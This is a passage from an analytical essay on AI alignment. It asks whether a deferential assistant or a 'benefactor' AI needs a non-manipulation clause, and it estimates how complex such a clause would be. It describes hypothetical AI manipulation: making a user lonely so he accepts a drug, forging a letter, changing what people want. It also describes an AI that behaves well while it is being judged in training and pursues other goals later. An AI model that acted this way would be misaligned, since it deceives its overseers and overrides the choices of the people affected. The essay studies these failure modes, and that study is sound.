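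The training context also matters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) explains the spread by comparing the persona that this context brings out with the model's default persona. Earlier work suggested that safety training selects a helpful and harmless assistant from the many characters a model can already imitate. If so, a short pointer might be enough to select a non-manipulative character. But the model could still imitate the other characters, and further training could bring one of them out. Previous studies have found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

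Some of these effects may be less robust than they appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to differences in response length. With lengths matched and meaning preserved, models again went back and forth between misalignment and good behaviour. The researchers also found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. If something as superficial as response length can have such a large effect, we can't safely infer a disposition's description length from how quickly a model learns it.

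None of these experiments compared deference with a non-manipulation clause to deference without one. The traits they trained were also fairly easy to recognise, since most people can tell that advice to damage a car is bad. A designer could train a model to avoid changing what Nora wants when she talks about television, then check whether it avoids changing what Tomas wants when he talks about music. The results for sycophancy suggest that the training might well generalise in this way. But somebody would first have to label the television conversations, and the ones that matter most would be hard to label because they would look like friendly conversations with a satisfied user.

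## Does acting on one's own idea of human good avoid the cost?

A designer could avoid labeling those conversations by building a benefactor, an assistant whose score doesn't depend on what Nora wants. It would lack the incentive that put her on the sofa, so the non-manipulation clause may seem unnecessary.

Whether a benefactor can do without the clause about manipulation depends on its idea of human good. Either approach looks simple if we compare its careless version with the careful version of the other. "Maximise pleasure" is shorter than any careful rule about manipulation, but "do what people want" is also shorter than any careful list of human goods. A fair comparison needs four dispositions: deference without the clause, deference with it, a benefactor that pursues one simple good, and a benefactor whose standard people could accept.

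Suppose Nora's novel is going badly. An assistant that defers without the clause gets her to want to watch television instead. One that defers with the clause tells her what is wrong with the draft when she asks, and helps with whatever she decides. A benefactor that cares only about pleasure looks for a drug that will make her feel wonderful all day. A benefactor with an acceptable standard wants her to have friends, knowledge and achievements, and wants her life to be her own, so it urges her to finish the book but lets her stop.

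| Disposition | What the designer must specify | What it does to people's wants | Would people endorse the result beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference without the clause | A pointer to what people want | Makes them easier to satisfy | Mostly not, though they may approve afterwards |
| Deference with the clause | The pointer, and the line between counsel and manipulation | Influences them only by counsel | Mostly, though some will regret what they asked for |
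| Crude benefactor | One simple good, such as pleasure | Overrides them, or changes them if that produces more of the good | Only people who already think nothing else matters |
| Acceptable benefactor | Many goods, their weights, and probably the same line | Tries to improve them by counsel | Probably, if it gives their own choices enough weight |

### Bliss without consent

The crude benefactor is short to specify because its standard covers so little. The designer has to define pleasure, decide whose pleasure counts and choose how to add it up, but can leave out everything people want, so nothing in the goal protects their wants.

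Byrnes describes such a system in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. The brain-like AI he works on would have motives loosely based on the social side of human nature. One ingredient, related to what he calls "Sympathy Reward", would make the AI want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. He expects that this ingredient alone would produce a ruthless AI that might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Byrnes says this isn't the worst possible future, but he thinks we should aim higher.

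An assistant that defers without the clause could also put Tomas on a drip, but it would first have to make him want to be there. The crude benefactor can skip that step. Suppose, in invented units, that playing the cello gives him 6 units of pleasure a day and the drug gives him 100. Even if his hatred of the straps takes away 10 units, the drug still leaves him with 90, compared with 6 from the cello. A benefactor strong enough to ignore his objections can do all this openly.

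A weaker benefactor needs Tomas's consent, so it has a reason to manipulate him. Suppose he would accept the drug one time in ten after an honest description, and nine times in ten after a month in which the benefactor made him feel lonely and worthless. Honesty then yields an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4 units a day, and manipulation yields 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 6 = 90.6, which soon makes up for the bad month. Like an agent with the frozen objective, the benefactor gets no direct reward for changing what Tomas wants but can still gain by it. Benefactors with nobler standards can also gain by manipulation. One that thinks Nora should write might forge a letter from an admiring editor on the evening she decides to stop.

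Byrnes would add another ingredient, related to what he calls "Approval Reward", which involves pride, self-image, and respect for social norms and other people's preferences. In effect, this adds a clause about norms and preferences to the crude benefactor's goal. He worries that the desire for pleasure would eventually win anyway, through the same gradual shift in norms that he fears from an AI that wants paperclips. But he isn't sure, and says the combination might be fine. He also considers that human societies may be drifting the same way without help from AI.

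Some people would welcome the result. Carlsmith says various friends of his endorse ethical views that allow people to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a machine that supplies experiences without any contact with reality, though he admits that his social circles are unusual. He also suggests that even people who want as much pleasure as possible might, on reflection, split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure.

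### Teaching friendship to aliens

Benefactors who aim at something better than pleasure may also override what others want. In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares imagined people meeting a young alien civilisation. They could grant its wishes, leave it alone to mature, or teach it the meaning of friendship, and he guessed they would choose the last. He also said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He concluded that people may be kind without being pseudokind, because their concern for weaker creatures includes a wish to influence how those creatures develop.

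Friendship is a better gift than heroin, and the aliens might be grateful for it, but their gratitude would prove little if we had taught them to feel it. It also matters how we taught them. Telling them stories about our friends would be counsel, because they could ignore the stories, but many people who value friendship would object to altering the aliens' childhoods so that none of them could grow up solitary. A benefactor whose only standard is that friendship is good has no basis for distinguishing these methods, and will choose whichever works more reliably.

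Another participant in the exchange thought that doing right by someone means doing what that person would count as doing right by them. This definition would rule out the altered childhoods if the aliens would have objected to them. But an agent that follows it defers to others instead of acting on its own idea of what is good, so its designer again has to specify the pointer and the clause.

Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. One example is a utilitarian upset that Jim sits drunk in front of trashy television when Mozart would give him more pleasure. Most standards for judging how good the world is apply everywhere, including Jim's living room. A designer could write one that ranks worlds only by how well people respect each other's boundaries, but Carlsmith says such standards are rare in practice.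 A designer who based a benefactor's standard on a familiar theory of the good would therefore probably give the benefactor meddling preferences.

### What an acceptable standard includes

Arbital quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena to show how many things people value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, adventure, a good reputation, freedom, self-expression, and power and experiences of achievement. People who value freedom, self-expression, power or achievement would presumably reject a standard that omitted those values.

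A benefactor's standard of human good has to include freedom itself. Arbital argues that an agent would protect freedom for the sake of other goods only while it is weak. A weak agent that cares only about happiness may give people a little more freedom because that makes them happier. A powerful agent with the same goal has better options, such as making a large number of brains and setting them to maximum happiness.

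The designer then has to define freedom. If it means being able to do what one wants, a benefactor can make Nora perfectly free by getting her to want only what she already has. A prisoner who has learned to love her cell would also be free. To exclude such cases, the standard has to specify which influences leave a person's wants her own, as the non-manipulation clause must. The benefactor also has to find out what Nora has decided before it can respect her decision, so it needs at least part of the pointer.

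The designer must also decide how much autonomy counts against everything else. In a simple version, the benefactor chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = G(π) − w M(π),

where G is the total of the other goods, M is the amount of manipulation, and w is the penalty for each unit of it. With w = 50, the assistant won't commit one unit of manipulation to give Nora a better evening worth 5, but it will do so to give her a drug worth 1,000. A more powerful agent can find larger gains, so no fixed penalty is safe unless the other goods have a ceiling. The designer could instead give the rule against manipulation absolute priority. That is short to state, but the benefactor then follows the same rule on manipulation as a deferring agent with the clause.

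The designer also has to choose whose manipulation M counts. If M counts everybody's, the assistant will trick Nora into staying at home to prevent her from tricking two of her friends. If it counts only the assistant's own, the assistant will leave her alone or try to talk her out of it. This choice takes only about one bit once the designer has defined manipulation, but neither version of M means anything without that definition.

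### Standards with no place for autonomy

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguished three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well. Hedonistic theories count pleasure and pain, desire-fulfilment theories count satisfied desires, and objective list theories count things such as knowledge and friendship whether or not the person wants them. None of these theories has to treat autonomy as good in itself, so a benefactor might adopt one to avoid the clause.

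A hedonistic benefactor doesn't need the clause, because it doesn't object to manipulation that increases total pleasure. It may still let Nora choose her television series, since she usually knows best what she will enjoy. But once the assistant can predict her enjoyment better than she can, it has no reason to ask her. The designer avoids the added complexity of the clause, but people who reject the drip will also reject this benefactor.

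A desire-fulfilment theory doesn't avoid the clause, because it gives a benefactor the same incentive as a deferring agent.

An objective list without autonomy is a harder case for the claim that a benefactor needs the clause. Suppose the list contains friendship, knowledge and achievement. Some of these seem to limit manipulation by themselves. If the assistant drugged a neighbour into liking Nora, he wouldn't be much of a friend, and if it secretly gave her every idea for her novel, the novel would hardly be her achievement. But if it had conditioned her from childhood to love physics, she might still know a great deal of physics. A benefactor with this list could treat adults as a strict boarding school treats its pupils, without ever having to consider whether its influence was legitimate.

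So a benefactor can have a rich standard without the clause, and some people might accept it. But most people presumably want a say in what they become, and would find it hard to accept a standard that left this out. A designer can ask people whether they accept the standard before the system exists, so the agent itself needn't contain a test for this. If the designer instead tells the agent to keep its standard acceptable as people change, the agent can do this by changing the people, and it therefore needs the clause.

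### How long a full standard might be

Frankena's list has just under eighty words. At ten bits a word, specifying it takes about 780 bits for a learner that already knows what the words mean. The items fall into eighteen groups, and giving each group a ten-bit weight adds 180 bits. If the value of each group also depends on how much there is of every other group, accounting for the 153 pairs could add another 1,530 bits. These figures only illustrate how the length grows. For a learner that doesn't know the words, the standard could be far longer, and Arbital claims that no one could encode the list in a page of Python code.

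According to Arbital, factual reasoning has a compact core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection favoured humans who could find fruit trees and recognise poisonous snakes, and the same core abilities later let humans discover general relativity. Arbital argues that values have no such core, so an AI that learns to act well in a few kinds of case may act badly in a new one. The clause might have the same problem, because a system could learn not to flatter or threaten people and still not recognise that it shouldn't alter the aliens' childhoods.

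In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one part of human value can destroy nearly all the rest. For example, a mind might seek the feelings people most enjoy without caring whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Another mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Arbital gives a numerical example in which an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. Autonomy could be another such part; Yudkowsky's short description of a good future includes "freely choosing".

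In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace doubts that any small error in a system's idea of human values would ruin everything. She points out that the usual examples involve a person who tries to write down human values by hand and forgets something large, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that has learned from many faces will usually produce something much more like a face, and a system might likewise learn what human flourishing looks like from many scenarios, though she doesn't expect it to learn human values exactly.

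Carlsmith takes a similar view of the theory behind fragility, which is that two standards can agree in familiar cases but diverge when an agent searches a much larger space for whatever scores highest by one of them. He says this isn't an airtight argument that the standard has to be exactly right. He also points out that the argument, as he states it, sets no limit on how small a difference matters, so it might imply that most people's values are bad by one another's standards.

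Grace's comparison seems strongest for an agent that aims at the kind of good life it has seen in its examples. An agent that searches for the highest score may find something that its learned model rates as flourishing but no person would. A commenter on her essay expects any maximiser to find and exploit such "bugs". Grace also stresses that people might be able to correct an AI's values over time. The outcome would then depend on whether they can do so faster than its influence grows. If she is right about learning, a system trained on a lot of human writing can easily learn a benefactor's standard, but for the same reason it can probably learn the non-manipulation clause easily too.

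The research organisation Forethought also argues, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of outcomes, and that a society which reached this range must have deliberately aimed for it. But a narrow range can have a short description. For example, a universe full of hedonium is an extremely specific outcome that takes only a few words to describe. So even if Forethought is right, we can't infer the number of bits in an acceptable standard from how few outcomes satisfy it.

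Even a narrow target can be likely to be hit if somebody aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, considers whether powerful people would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. If they would, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. Similarly, an AI's chance of having a good standard depends on what its developers select for, as well as on how long the standard is.

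### Specifying a disposition and getting it from training

The argument that careful deference is more complex than it looked can lead to advice that designers may as well specify a benefactor, or to a forecast that training will probably produce one. The advice depends on how careful deference compares with an acceptable benefactor. If both need much the same clause, the clause adds about the same length to each and gives designers little reason to prefer the benefactor. The forecast also has to include the careless dispositions, because training could produce those too.

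Suppose that, for a well-read system, the crude benefactor takes 20 bits, deference without the clause takes 22, deference with the ten-bit clause takes 32, and the acceptable benefactor, which includes the same clause, takes 42. These lengths are invented. If these four were the only possibilities, a simplicity prior would give about 80 per cent of the weight to the crude benefactor, about 20 per cent to deference without the clause, about 0.02 per cent to deference with it, and about 0.00002 per cent to the acceptable benefactor.

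Suppose the clause takes twenty bits. Both careful dispositions become about 1,024 times less likely, and the careless ones gain nearly all the weight that the careful ones lose. Even if the acceptable benefactor didn't need the clause and stayed at 42 bits, its tiny share would grow by only about 0.02 per cent. A longer clause therefore makes good deference less likely without making a good benefactor noticeably more likely.

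These are the weights before any training, which then changes them according to what the developers reward. People dislike a benefactor that openly overrides them, so their ratings count against it. In the example, the prior odds are 4 to 1 for the crude benefactor over deference without the clause. Twelve independent ratings, each twice as probable under deference, would change the odds to 1,024 to 1 for deference. But the same ratings may not favour deference with the clause over deference without it, because a happily humming Tomas gives high ratings too. Training on approval could therefore remove the crude benefactor but leave the assistant that puts Nora on the sofa.

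It might not remove even the crude benefactor if the system knows people are judging it. Arbital warns that an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. A crude benefactor that had learned this could respect Tomas's choices throughout training and look for the drug later.

So a designer who wanted a careful benefactor would still have to label training cases, such as the evening when a forged letter keeps Nora writing.
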